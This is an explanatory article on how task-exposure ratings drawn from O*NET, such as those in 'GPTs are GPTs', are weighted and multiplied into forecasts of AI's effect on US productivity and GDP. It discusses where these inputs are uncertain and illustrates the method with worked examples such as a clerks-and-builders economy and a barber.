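# How task-exposure scores become estimates of AI's effect on GDP

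## The question and the chain of estimates

Task-based forecasts of AI's economic effect start with a list of the tasks that make up people's jobs. The forecaster rates which tasks AI could speed up, assumes how widely people will use it and how much time it will save them, and turns the result into a single productivity or GDP figure for a whole economy. The method is attractive because nobody can observe next decade's GDP, but it is already fairly clear whether a chatbot would help someone draft an invoice.

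Forecasters who work this way nevertheless end up far apart. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimated that AI would raise US total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, calculated that the models it already had could add 1.8 percentage points to the growth of US labour productivity in every year of a decade. Both start from the same task data: O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and the tasks that belong to them. (Anthropic calls its figure an exercise and not a prediction, because it leaves out both the pace of adoption and any improvement in the models.)

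### Output, productivity and wages

Some of that distance is a matter of units, so the units come first.

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the sum of the value that each industry adds. A baker who buys $4 worth of flour and electricity and sells the bread for $10 has added $6. Only that $6 counts as the baker's contribution to GDP, because the miller's and the power company's contributions are counted separately.

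Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to all inputs together, both labour and capital (equipment, buildings, software and the like). The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?*, explains the distinction with three firms that dig trenches. Alice employs ten people who dig a mile a day by hand. Bob gets the same mile from two people and an excavator that costs as much as eight more workers. Bob's labour productivity is five times Alice's, but their TFP is equal, because they spend the same on inputs and dig the same length of trench. Carlos also has two people and an excavator, but digs a mile and a half a day. His TFP is 50% higher than Bob's, for reasons that may be hard to identify, such as better scheduling or training.

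The two measures move together in a known way. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology*, a chapter of its methods handbook, gives the relation:

growth in labour productivity ≈ growth in TFP + (capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour worked) + (labour's share of income × growth in the skill and experience of the workforce)

A technology that raises TFP will raise labour productivity by more if firms respond by investing. Anthropic assumes that they do, and its estimate of 1.8 points a year of labour productivity growth corresponds to 1.08 points a year of TFP growth. Over ten years that adds up to roughly 11%, about 16 times Acemoglu's 0.66%. Comparing the headline numbers (18 and 0.66) would suggest a gap of 27 times, but the first measures labour productivity and the second measures TFP.

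US labour productivity has grown by 2.1% a year both since 1947 and since late 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Anthropic's estimate would nearly double that rate. Acemoglu's works out at a TFP gain of less than 0.07% a year, which would barely show in statistics that the bureau publishes to one decimal place.

The wage bill and the labour share come up at nearly every step. The wage bill is the total that employers pay in wages. An occupation's wage-bill share is the number of people in it times their average wage, divided by that total. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers; the rest goes to the owners of capital.

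### Why the unit is the task

In *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market*, Autor and Price (2013) define a task as a unit of work activity that produces output, as distinct from a skill, which is something a worker has. Economists treat a job as a bundle of tasks because a machine usually takes over some of them and leaves the rest. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) argued that computers replaced people in tasks that follow explicit rules, and made people more productive at problem-solving and complex communication. In US data, they found that almost half of the shift in demand towards college-educated workers that their model could explain came from task changes inside occupations that kept the same name, which a count of jobs by title would have missed.

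Language models can now do some problem-solving and communication tasks, so dividing tasks into rule-following and all others no longer separates the tasks machines can do from the ones they can't. Forecasters need a new rating of the tasks, which is the second link in the chain.

### The chain, step by step

1. *Task list.* The forecaster takes the tasks of each occupation from O\*NET. "Maintain equipment service records" is a typical entry.
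2. *Exposure rating.* A person or a language model follows written instructions, called a rubric, and judges for each task whether AI could cut the time it takes by a set amount (often half) at equal quality. A task that passes is "exposed". The label says nothing about whether anyone uses AI for it.
3. *Weighting by wages.* The forecaster adds up the wages that employers pay for the exposed tasks. An hour of a surgeon's exposed work then counts for more than an hour of a receptionist's.
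4. *Feasibility and adoption.* Some exposed tasks would cost more to hand to AI than the saving is worth, and some firms will not bother. The feasibility share is the part of exposed tasks in which using AI would pay within the period; the adoption rate is the part of firms, workers or tasks that use it at a given time. Forecasters apply one or the other, or sometimes both.
5. *Task-level saving.* This is the fraction of time or cost that AI removes from a task when somebody does use it.
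6. *Aggregation to TFP.* Hulten's theorem, which *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* uses in a version adapted to tasks, holds that a small efficiency gain in one activity raises TFP by that gain times the activity's share of the economy. Since the earlier steps measure everything as a share of wages, the forecaster multiplies by the labour share to get a share of the whole economy.
7. *Conversion to GDP.* Higher TFP makes investment more profitable. Firms add capital, and output rises by more than TFP did.

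Steps 2 to 6 amount to one multiplication:

TFP gain ≈ exposed share of wages × share of that work in which people use AI × saving × labour share

Studies often share exposure ratings as well as a task list. In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) trace one set of ratings through the studies that reuse it. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, a team led from OpenAI, produced those ratings in 2023 for *GPTs are GPTs*, and Acemoglu is among the economists who have used them. The ratings record what a language model of early 2023 could do with American job descriptions. The original paper acknowledged these limits, but Lund and colleagues show that later users often pass on the scores without the caveats. Two studies that use the same ratings can agree without either confirming the other.

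### Clerks and builders

Suppose an economy has two occupations. Clerks earn 40% of all wages and builders earn 60%. The raters judge that half of the clerks' work and a tenth of the builders' work are exposed.

The exposed part of the wage bill is then 0.5 × 40% + 0.1 × 60% = 26%. If people come to use AI in half of that work, it affects 13% of the wage bill. If AI also cuts the labour cost of those tasks by 30%, the economy can produce the same output with 0.3 × 13% = 3.9% less spending on labour.

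But labour is only one input. If the labour share is 0.6, the saving is 0.6 × 3.9% = 2.3% of all costs, which is the gain in TFP.

The last step depends on how much firms invest. If they buy no new equipment, GDP rises by 2.3%, the same as TFP. If they invest until capital has grown as fast as output, GDP rises by 3.9%, which is the 2.3% plus capital's share (0.4) times its own 3.9% growth. This matches the percentage fall in labour costs, because the forecaster multiplies that fall by the labour share to get TFP, and full investment in effect divides by the labour share again. Hours worked stay the same, so labour productivity also rises by 3.9%.

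Now change one input at a time.

| Change | Exposed wages | Labour cost saved | TFP | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 3.9% | 2.3% | 3.9% |
| People use AI in a quarter of exposed work, not half | 26% | 2.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| AI saves 60%, not 30% | 26% | 7.8% | 4.7% | 7.8% |
| A fifth of builders' work is exposed, not a tenth | 32% | 4.8% | 2.9% | 4.8% |
| Labour share is 0.5, not 0.6 | 26% | 3.9% | 2.0% | 3.9% |

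The answer is proportional to both the use of AI and the saving, so halving either one halves the answer. Doubling the builders' rating raises the answer by only 23%, because the rating is one part of a sum and doubling it adds only 6 points of wages. Changing the labour share changes TFP in proportion but does not change GDP, as long as investment responds in full.

Input errors also multiply. If four inputs are each twice as high, the result is 16 times as high, which is about the gap between Acemoglu's and Anthropic's estimates. People could reasonably disagree by a factor of two about, for example, how much office work will involve AI in ten years.

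*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) repeats Acemoglu's multiplication with a new figure for the task-level gain. That figure comes from experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks, together with a projection in which task times fall by 8% a year. Multiplying a task share of 19.9% by a productivity effect of 175.1% and a labour share of 57% gives about 20% over ten years, some thirty times Acemoglu's result.

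Better models don't explain all of that. The new product leaves out the feasibility share, one of the four numbers Acemoglu multiplies, so it in effect treats every exposed task as worth handing to AI. The 175.1% also has to be a rise in output per hour, because AI cannot remove more than 100% of the time a task takes. The matching cut in time is about 64%, and using that figure instead lowers the product from 20% to about 7%. Neither convention is exact for changes this large, since Hulten's theorem is about small ones, but a reader who sees only the final percentage cannot tell which was used.

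### Which inputs are counted, judged or assumed

The numbers in the chain vary widely in reliability. The Bureau of Labor Statistics collects data on employment and wages by occupation, so anyone can look up how much of the US wage bill goes to clerks. The labour share is also measured, but in several ways. The Bureau put it at 53.0% for the third quarter of 2026, the lowest in a series that begins in 1947. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* uses 57%, and Anthropic uses 64%. In the invented economy, the lowest of these gives a TFP gain of 2.1% and the highest 2.5%, so this choice explains little of the spread in published forecasts.

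To score exposure, a rater reads a one-line description of a task and judges whether AI could halve the time it takes, usually without seeing anyone do the work. The hours assigned to each task can be a judgement too. To weight tasks within an occupation, Anthropic asked Claude how workers divide their time, and Claude estimated that programmers spend 23% of it writing and maintaining code and 15% analysing and rewriting programs. These estimates then enter the same formula as official wage data, where the two are hard to tell apart.

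Researchers have measured the task-level saving for a limited number of tasks, using randomised trials in which some workers get an AI tool and others do not. Anthropic lists earlier trials that found savings of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and also one kind of result where AI made people slower. It based its own estimate on Claude's reading of 100,000 conversations, which put the average saving at about 80% but did not count the time people spend checking or reworking the output afterwards. In the clerks-and-builders economy, a 14% saving raises TFP by 1.1% and an 80% saving raises it by 6.2%. Trials can narrow that range for the tasks they cover, but for other tasks forecasters have to extrapolate from different kinds of work.

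Feasibility and adoption over the coming decade are assumptions, even when the forecaster starts from a present-day survey. So are the response of investment and an unchanging list of tasks. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* openly assumes that the list won't change and leaves out the knock-on changes in prices and wages across the economy. Nobody can check these assumptions until the decade has passed, and some raise the estimate while others lower it. Anthropic assumes that everyone adopts AI within ten years, which raises its estimate, and that the models never improve, which lowers it. It suggests that 1.8 points could be an approximate lower bound as models progress, but that holds only if the gains from better models outweigh any shortfall in adoption, and the calculation includes neither.

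## The task lists: what O*NET records and omits

The US Department of Labor publishes O\*NET mainly to help people choose careers and public agencies plan training. GDP forecasters use it to divide up a country's wage bill, which it wasn't designed to do.

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) uses O*NET version 27.2, which lists 19,265 tasks. Version 30.2, released in February 2026, has 18,796 occupation-task pairs across 923 occupations, according to *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026). Some papers give 1,016 occupations, the number of titles in the classification, but not all of those titles have data.

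### How O\*NET builds its lists

The National Center for O\*NET Development maintains the task statements, and a research contractor, RTI International, runs the survey behind them. Workers receive the current task list for their occupation and report whether each task is part of their job, how important it is and how often they do it. They can also write in tasks they think are missing. According to an archived O\*NET page, reviewers use these suggestions to revise existing statements or add "emerging tasks".

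RTI surveys workers in about three-quarters of occupations, according to O\*NET's application to renew the survey (O\*NET, 2024). It picks businesses from a commercial list of 18 million American establishments and then samples workers inside them. For the other occupations, which are usually small, new or hard to reach, it surveys experts, who must have at least five years' experience as a worker, trainer or supervisor in the occupation. Response rates are falling, and the programme expects to use experts for up to 40% of occupations by February 2027.

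O\*NET's task ratings come from small samples. RTI finishes surveying an occupation through employers once it has 15 usable copies of each of three questionnaires. Each worker fills in one of the three, and all of them rate the tasks, so at least 45 people rate the tasks in each occupation. Experts fill in all three, so an occupation rated by experts can have fewer respondents. One sample record in O\*NET's *Task Statements*, about conducting surveys and collecting data, is based on 26 respondents. O\*NET warns that its estimates are meant to help users tell occupations apart and may not capture differences between jobs in different industries.

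O\*NET publishes new survey data once a year. The August 2026 release, described in O\*NET's *What's New?* (2026), updated 208 occupations with data from workers and experts and added emerging tasks to 49. Since 912 occupations have such data, updating them all at that pace would take more than four years. An earlier release, 29.0, covered only 101 occupations, according to O\*NET's *Office of Management and Budget Clearance* page, and at that pace updating them all would take about nine years. A forecaster who downloads the newest version therefore gets both recent and old descriptions.

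Each task belongs to exactly one occupation. To make occupations comparable, O\*NET's analysts also link tasks to Detailed Work Activities (DWAs), more general statements that many occupations share. *O\*NET Work Activities Project Technical Report* (Hansen, Norton and colleagues, 2014) describes an overhaul of these activities that aimed to make them more useful for career exploration and human resources. Version 27.2 of O\*NET had 2,087 DWAs. A task can be linked to several, one or none.

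The human raters in *GPTs are GPTs* mostly rated the 2,087 activities instead of the 19,265 tasks, which was much less work, and the tasks inherited the activities' ratings. But one activity can cover very different work. "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both a casino cashier who cashes cheques for patrons at a window and an online merchant who works entirely on a computer, emailing customers to confirm that their orders have shipped. A single rating will be wrong for one of them, and the raters mostly did not know which occupations an activity came from. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge the resulting discrepancies and collected extra ratings where disagreement was large. They also used GPT-4 as a rater, and it avoided this problem because it was shown each task together with its occupation.

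### Hours, which O\*NET does not record

Employers mostly pay for time. To work out what part of an occupation's wages goes to exposed tasks, a forecaster needs to know how workers divide their hours:

time share of a task = times per day × length of each instance ÷ hours worked per day

O\*NET's *Task Ratings* file contains three scales: importance, relevance and frequency. The frequency scale, set out in O\*NET's *Task Categories*, has seven bands from "Yearly or less" to "Hourly or more", so a task that someone does eight times a day falls in the same band as one they do sixty times. O\*NET has no data on how long a task takes each time. Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating time spent on work tasks* that the American Time Use Survey doesn't fill this gap, because its categories are too coarse for individual work tasks.

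Forecasters use substitutes, and the choice of substitute matters a great deal. Suppose a barber has four tasks and a seven-hour day, and AI could halve the time spent recording payments and ordering supplies but could not help with the rest.

| Task | Type | Exposed | Times a day | Minutes each time | Minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut hair | Core | No | 12 | 30 | 360 |
| Clean instruments | Core | No | 12 | 2.5 | 30 |
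| Record payments | Supplemental | Yes | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| Order supplies | Supplemental | Yes | 0.2 | 90 | 18 |

If every task counts equally, 50% of the barber's job is exposed. If core tasks count double, the figure is 33%. Weighting by how often the barber does each task gives 34%. The exposed tasks actually take 30 of the barber's 420 working minutes, or 7%.

Eloundou and colleagues found that barbers had "reasonably high exposure" when the analysis ignored the importance of each task, a result they call curious. Weighting tasks by importance may not be enough to fix this, however. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that barbers rate both cutting hair and sterilising instruments as highly important, though they surely spend far longer cutting hair.

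*GPTs are GPTs* mostly gives core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones. O\*NET calls a task core if at least 67% of respondents say it is relevant to their job and its average importance is at least 3 out of 5. Every other task is supplemental. The categories come from survey answers, but the two-to-one ratio is a convention and doesn't measure time. The invented barber, for example, spends thirty times as long cutting hair as recording payments. *Working with AI* (2025), a study of how people use Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, raises 2 to the power of the importance rating and multiplies by relevance, so a task rated 5 gets sixteen times the weight of an equally relevant task rated 1. This may be closer to how jobs work, but it still measures importance rather than time, and some vital tasks, such as a surgeon's checklist, are quick.

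Other researchers have tried to estimate time from frequency. *Opening the Frey/Osborne Black Box* (2016) gave each frequency band a share of the working day, with larger shares for more frequent bands. Bouquet and Sheffi convert the survey answers on relevance and frequency into shares that add up to one for each occupation. This approach relies on workers' reports and uses no language model, but it treats a one-minute payment and a half-hour haircut as equal if they happen equally often. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared a ranking of tasks by frequency alone with their own ranking by time. The two had a statistically significant relationship in only 131 of 876 occupations, and in those it was negative on average.

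Anthropic used Claude's guesses at the share of working time each task takes, which can in principle account for how long a task such as a haircut lasts. But according to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, Anthropic checked only whether differently worded prompts gave consistent shares, and did not compare the shares with any outside record of working time. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked a language model how long each task takes and combined the answers with O\*NET's task frequencies, the total exceeded the hours people work.

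Their own method uses GPT-5.2 only to judge which task in each pair within an occupation takes longer per instance. A standard optimisation program then looks for task lengths that are consistent with this ranking and add up to a seven-hour day when multiplied by O\*NET's frequencies. If several solutions fit, it picks the one with the widest gap between the longest and shortest task. To test the ranking, the researchers recruited 10 or 11 workers in each of five occupations, including lawyers and software developers. The method's ranking matched the workers' combined ranking about as well as an individual worker's typically did.

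That is decent evidence for the order of the tasks and weaker evidence for the minutes. In 64% of occupations the program found no solution until the researchers dropped part of the ranking, and the preference for a wide gap is an assumption. Still, some of the changes are too large to put down to such details:

| Occupation | Exposed share of tasks | Exposed share of time |
|---|---|---|
| Massage therapists | 44% | 16% |
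| Forest and conservation workers | 29% | about 4% |
| Actuaries | 37% | 89% |

Massage therapists write treatment plans and keep records, but they spend most of their time giving massages. Actuaries have many small tasks that involve talking to people, but they spend most of the day on a few long analytical ones. Weighting tasks by time lowers exposure for most occupations and raises it for those at the top. Eleven of the 25 occupations ranked most exposed under the core weights drop out of the top 25, including telemarketers, travel agents and bookkeeping clerks. Their replacements include economists, statisticians and computer programmers.

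The two shifts move a GDP forecast in opposite directions, and the net effect depends on how many people work in each occupation and what they earn. The shifts don't offset each other in a list of "jobs most at risk", so the list is more sensitive to them than the GDP total is.

### Whether a job is the sum of its tasks

Even with better weights, exposure scores depend on the assumption that the listed tasks add up to the job. Eloundou and colleagues write that it is unclear how far occupations can be broken down into tasks at all, and that their exposure analysis would largely fail if the breakdown misrepresents how people do most of their work. Any estimate that uses their scores depends on the same assumption.

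Task lists omit some of what makes a person good at a job, such as a nurse noticing that a patient seems off or a shop manager knowing which supplier to ring when a delivery is late. Lund and colleagues argue that a task list can hold only what someone can itemise, which leaves out judgement, trust and relationships. They point to a study in which three recent models applied the same rubric and disagreed most about supervisors and about jobs that mix mental with physical work. This fits their argument, though the models might also disagree because the descriptions of those jobs are vague. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explicitly allow one hour of an eight-hour day for unlisted tasks, breaks and the like, but the figure is a guess. If AI cannot speed up most of the unlisted work, the exposed share is too high.

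Tasks also depend on one another. Eloundou and colleagues note that workers often cannot begin one task until another is complete, and that a single task can contain some steps that AI could do more easily than others. An accountant who drafts a report in half the time gains little if the figures for it still arrive on Friday. Calculating the effect of such bottlenecks is part of the later step from task savings to productivity. Some tasks also overlap, as when a barber chats with a customer while cutting hair, but any scheme in which time shares add up to one working day must treat them as if they happened at separate times.

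The hardest omission to deal with is work that does not exist yet. The International Labour Organization, the UN agency for work, observes in *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026) that past technologies mostly changed how firms organised work rather than simply replacing existing tasks one for one. O\*NET can add a task only after workers have begun to do it, and it also omits some existing work. Lund and colleagues found that it has no separate occupation for the data workers who prepare AI training data. A fixed list misses the value of new products and services, which makes a forecast too low. It also misses new chores, such as checking a model's output, which makes the forecast too high, and nobody knows which error is larger.

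Task lists go out of date as the work within occupations changes. Autor, Levy and Murnane found large changes within occupations over several decades, but British data suggest less change over a short period. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2025) found that exposure rose between 2017 and 2023–24 mainly because more people worked in exposed occupations, not because the tasks within occupations changed. The survey it used has only broad categories of activity, so it would miss a change from, say, writing reports to editing a machine's drafts. Even so, a five-year-old list is probably a smaller problem for estimates of exposure today than for a forecast that runs to 2035.

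### Taking the American list abroad

Few countries have detailed and regularly updated task data; the ILO names the United States, Italy and Germany among them. Researchers elsewhere often use O\*NET and match American occupations to their own. This requires a crosswalk, a table that pairs the occupation codes of two classifications, and the matches are not always exact.

Lund and colleagues describe two studies that had to match US occupation codes to another classification. Humlum and Vestergaard, who studied chatbot use in Denmark, converted US codes to the international classification and could track only the occupations with a clean match. Serôdio, who studied employment and pay in the United Kingdom, matched US codes to British ones, which meant assuming that the paired occupations are equivalent. The British approach keeps more occupations than the Danish one, but it gives a British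 paralegal an American paralegal's task list. The ILO warns that people with the same job title can do quite different work in different countries, depending on the structure of the economy, workers' education and how much employment is informal. A GDP estimate made this way can reflect a country's mix of jobs and wages, but not how people there do those jobs.

The alternative is to ask workers, as the UK's Skills and Employment Surveys have done since 1997. People in paid work rate how important different activities are in their own job. Henseke and colleagues used the 2023–24 round, in which nearly 5,800 respondents each rated up to 44 activities. Language models rated the exposure of every activity in each of 25 broad occupational groups, and the researchers weighted those ratings by each worker's answers, from 1 for "essential" down to 0 for "not at all important". Each job gets its own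 score, so two office managers can score differently if one writes long reports and the other mostly deals with staff. Both would get the same score under a measure based on O\*NET.

The extra detail seems to help predict who uses AI. A one-standard-deviation rise in the British score was associated with a 12-point higher probability that a worker reported using AI, and several established measures added nothing significant once Henseke and colleagues controlled for their score. The comparison somewhat favours the new score, because the same respondents rated the tasks and reported their AI use.

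The survey's activities, however, are much vaguer than O\*NET's. "Analysing complex problems" means different things to an engineer and a social worker, and the survey's designers wanted to measure demand for general skills, not to describe anyone's whole job. Workers also rate how important an activity is, not how long it takes, so the survey gives forecasters no better way than O\*NET to divide wages among activities.

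## What an exposure score measures

Most studies use or adapt the test from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou et al.) to judge which of the listed tasks AI could speed up. The paper counts a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, would let a person finish it in half the time or less at equal quality. Equal quality means that whoever receives the work would not notice, or would not care, that a model had helped.

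"GPTs are GPTs" calls its threshold of a 50% time saving "somewhat arbitrary". The researchers chose a number that raters could easily interpret, and they set it high because they expected real savings to fall short of the raters' estimates. A task that AI shortens by 40% counts as unexposed, and a task that AI shortens by 55% counts the same as one it shortens by 95%. An exposure score therefore shows how much of the work meets the threshold but not how much time AI saves.

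### The four classes

Raters picture a worker of average skill who has a laptop and OpenAI's most powerful language model of the time. That model could take in about 2,000 words and knew nothing about the past year unless the user supplied it. Raters then put each task into one of four classes:

- *E0, no exposure.* The model cannot halve the time, or the task needs a lot of contact with people in person. Repairing equipment after an inspection is E0, because more than half of the work needs hands.
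- *E1, direct exposure.* A chatbot alone can halve the time. Typical cases are writing, editing, translating and summarising documents of medium length.
- *E2, tool-dependent exposure.* A chatbot alone can't, but the rater finds it easy to imagine software built on the model that could, such as a program that searches a company's own files.
- *E3, exposure through images.* The worker would also need a system that can view, caption and create pictures. Eloundou and colleagues merge E3 into E2 in all their results.

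Some of the worked examples given to raters are generous in rating tasks as exposed. Applying "theoretical expertise and innovation" to new technology, a task for computer scientists, gets E1 on the grounds that a model can learn the theory in training. Negotiating a contract gets E2 because each side could write down its position and let a model resolve the differences, though many people would have to agree to work that way. An allergist's prescribing also gets E2, even though a doctor still makes the final decision.

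### Alpha, beta and zeta

Three scores come from the same labels:

alpha = share of tasks in E1

beta = share in E1 + ½ × share in E2

zeta = share in E1 + share in E2

A job with ten equally important tasks, of which two are E1, four are E2 and four are E0, has an alpha of 20%, a beta of 40% and a zeta of 60%. Eloundou and colleagues treat alpha as a lower bound and zeta as an upper bound, and they use beta unless they state otherwise.

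Beta is easy to misread as a share of tasks. A job has a beta of 50% if all its tasks are E2, but also if half are E1 and the rest E0. A chatbot alone would halve the time needed for half the tasks in the second job, but for none in the first.

Human raters placed 15% of all tasks in E1, and GPT-4 placed 14% of the same tasks there. With E2 included, the figures are 47% and 56%. On the beta score, about 80% of US workers are in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% are in occupations with at least half. The share with at least half depends heavily on the choice of score. Using the human labels, it is 3% on alpha and 49% on zeta. The version that Eloundou and colleagues published in *Science* in 2024 leads with the two ends of the range, 1.8% of jobs for simple chatbots and just over 46% with added software.

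Exposed tasks are concentrated in well-paid work. According to Mouchel and colleagues, the average beta in the 2023 ratings is 0.50 for the best-paid fifth of workers and 0.18 for the worst-paid fifth. A forecaster who weights tasks by wages will therefore usually get a larger exposed share than one who counts tasks.

### What newer ratings have found

The 2023 labels date from early that year, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 models. Chatbots can now read much longer documents and search the web, so some of the original examples of E2 software are now ordinary chatbot features. Even so, newer ratings are not consistently higher.

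In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave three newer models the 2023 rubric and the same tasks. The models' average exposure scores differed by a factor of 3.6.

Mouchel and colleagues updated the rubric for a 2026 system that can browse the web and work in office software. Seven open-weight models (models that anyone can download) then applied it. Given little more than the rubric, the models produced an average score of 0.465, a third higher than the 2023 average of 0.348. Mouchel and colleagues then added news and research passages and facts about each occupation's working conditions, and told the models to split each task into parts and judge it by whichever part takes up most of the time. The average fell to 0.311, about a tenth below the 2023 figure. The seven models are much smaller than the best systems, which they are judging, and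 this may lower their scores.

Some occupations' scores changed a lot in a version of the index fitted to recorded use of Claude. Paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86, and court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21. The drop for court reporters looks odd, since software already transcribes speech. It may have occurred because the new rubric is for a system with no physical sensors, which would struggle to pick up speech in a courtroom.

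### Customer service as a test case

Readers often take "exposed" to mean "at risk". Michelle Yin complains in IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026) that public discussion merges partial automation, higher productivity and disappearing jobs into one indicator. These three outcomes are clearly different for customer service representatives.

In the 2023 rubric, one example of an E2 tool is software that suggests live replies to customer service agents. An E2 label on the task of answering customers means only that somebody could build software that halves the time the task takes.

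*Assistance and automation.* Exposure covers both tasks that software assists with and tasks it automates. Software assists when an agent reads its suggested reply and decides what to tell the customer, and it automates the task when a chatbot settles the complaint without an agent. Eloundou and colleagues asked GPT-4 to score automation separately, but *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) reports that those scores correlated at about 0.94 with beta across tasks, so the model hardly separated the two ideas.

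A task gets the same exposure label whether or not a call centre has bought software to help with it. Steele and Cruz describe an experiment with 5,000 call-centre workers in which suggested scripts raised the number of calls resolved per hour by 14%. That is about 12% less time per call, far below the 50% that the label requires. The label could still be right, because it also covers software that somebody might build.

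When calls are quicker, the same number of them takes fewer hours of work, but a company may answer more calls or expand. Steele and Cruz cite a study of nearly 22,000 firms in which the firms that spent the most on AI increased their headcount by 10.2% over two years, partly in customer service. They doubt that AI caused all of the increase, because even those firms spent little on it. They also cite other work that finds falling employment among younger workers in highly exposed occupations.

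The effect on pay depends on which part of the work AI takes over. According to research by Autor and Thompson that Steele and Cruz summarise, automating the expert parts of a job opens it to more people and lowers pay, while automating the simpler parts does the opposite. The same exposure label could apply to software that supplies the answers an experienced call-centre agent would know, which could lower pay, and to software that only types up notes after the call, which could raise it.

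### The half weight on tool-dependent tasks

Eloundou and colleagues gave E2 tasks half weight because firms would have to invest in extra tools before they could get the time saving. They did not derive the one-half from data. Mouchel and colleagues tested this weight by varying it from 0 to 1 and counting the US workers in occupations that score above 0.5.

| Weight on E2 and E3 | 2023 ratings | New ratings | New ratings fitted to Claude use |
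|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 million | 13.9 million | 8.6 million |
| 0.25 | 10.5 million | 23.9 million | 16.8 million |
| 0.5 | 36.2 million | 39.0 million | 30.1 million |
| 0.75 | 61.5 million | 46.0 million | 38.0 million |
| 1 | 74.1 million | 48.7 million | 45.0 million |

Both new indices give a higher number of exposed workers than the 2023 ratings when the weight on E2 tasks is 0.25 or below, and a lower number when it is 0.75 or above. At 0.5, one index gives a higher figure and the other a lower one. The choice of weight alone could therefore determine whether exposure appears to have risen or fallen since 2023. The 0.5 cut-off exaggerates the swings, because an occupation made up only of E2 tasks has a score equal to the weight, and many occupations cross the cut-off at about the same weight.

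A GDP estimate uses the average score, with no cut-off, so it changes more smoothly with the weight given to E2 and E3 tasks, but the change is still large. In GPT-4's 2023 ratings, 13.5% of tasks are E1 and 41.4% are E2 or E3. Before any weighting by hours or wages, the exposed share is 14% if E2 and E3 tasks get a weight of 0, 34% with a weight of one half and 55% with a weight of 1. Later steps multiply this share, so the choice of weight can change the final productivity figure by a factor of four.

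The new ratings are less sensitive to the weight on E2 and E3 tasks, because the models put only 12% to 24% of tasks in those categories. Given the average score of 0.311, raising the weight from 0 to 1 would multiply the exposed share by 1.5 to 2.3.

In 2023 the half weight was a reasonable shorthand, since few of the tools existed. Three years later, it covers tasks that need different treatment. If a chatbot now has the missing feature, the task belongs in E1 with full weight, and the 2026 rubric moves many such tasks there. If the software exists but many firms haven't bought it, the obstacle is adoption, which the forecaster usually allows for in a later step. Halving the weight as well would reduce the estimate twice for the same reason. If nobody has built the software after three years of heavy investment, that is some evidence that it is harder to make or less useful than the raters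 imagined, so even half weight may be too much.

The new ratings suggest that this last group is large. E2 and E3 shrank, and the figures imply that more of their lost share went to E0 than to E1. About 40% of tasks now count as exposed in any class, down from 55% in 2023. Raters in 2023 may have assumed too much of future software, but the newer models may also be too strict, particularly because they had to rate each task by its slowest part.

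Mouchel and colleagues conclude that no data can settle how much weight to give integrations "not yet built". That seems right for software that does not exist, because the answer depends on whether the index is meant to describe the present or a later date. But researchers can check whether a tool exists and whether it halves the time a task takes. Each task they check can move to E1 or E0, and the weight on E2 matters less as fewer tasks remain there.

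### Four earlier scores

Researchers were scoring occupations for automation well before ChatGPT, and several of the older scores are still in use.

Carl Frey and Michael Osborne (2017) scored whole jobs. They labelled 70 occupations by hand as fully automatable or not, then trained a statistical model to predict those labels from nine O\*NET ratings of things that are hard for machines, such as persuasion, originality and finger dexterity. The model gave each of 702 occupations a probability of full automation. Telemarketers and insurance underwriters scored near the top, and scores fell as pay rose. These scores can't be used in the multiplication that produces a GDP estimate, because a 0.9 probability that a job is fully automated doesn't mean that 90% of its work is exposed.

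Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) scored occupations by the abilities they require. They chose ten areas in which AI was advancing quickly, including translation, reading comprehension and image recognition, and asked 2,000 online respondents whether each could be used for each of the 52 abilities that O\*NET lists. An occupation's AI Occupational Exposure score (AIOE) averages the exposure of its abilities, weighted by how important and prevalent they are in the job. Genetic counsellors and financial examiners rank highest. The researchers standardised the scores to average zero, so they rank occupations but don't give a share of work, and a forecaster would have to choose a scale before using them.

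Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018) asked online workers to rate 2,069 of O\*NET's detailed work activities against 23 criteria for machine learning, such as whether data were available and whether the work followed rules. High stakes lowered a task's score. When Steele and Cruz recalculated the scores, almost every occupation scored near the middle of the five-point scale (mean 3.46, standard deviation 0.11). Mechanical drafters and morticians scored highest. Eloundou and colleagues built on this approach but replaced the 23 criteria with one question about time.

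Michael Webb (2020) used patents instead of raters. He extracted verb-object pairs from the titles of AI patents and looked for similar pairs in about 18,000 O\*NET task descriptions. Occupations whose tasks resemble many patents score highly, and wastewater treatment operators rank first. Steele and Cruz suggest they rank first because robots and scientific equipment are easier to patent than software built around a language model.

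### Exposure to AI, or just desk work?

Lund and colleagues summarise a study by Frank and colleagues (2025) that compared a decade of exposure scores. It found that the scores were weakly, and sometimes negatively, correlated, and that no single score predicted unemployment risk well. According to the ILO, measures from the era of computerisation mostly picked out lower-paid workers in routine jobs, while recent ones pick out analytical and managerial work. Some of this disagreement is legitimate because the scores refer to different technologies, and a job that a robot could do may include no tasks that a chatbot could do.

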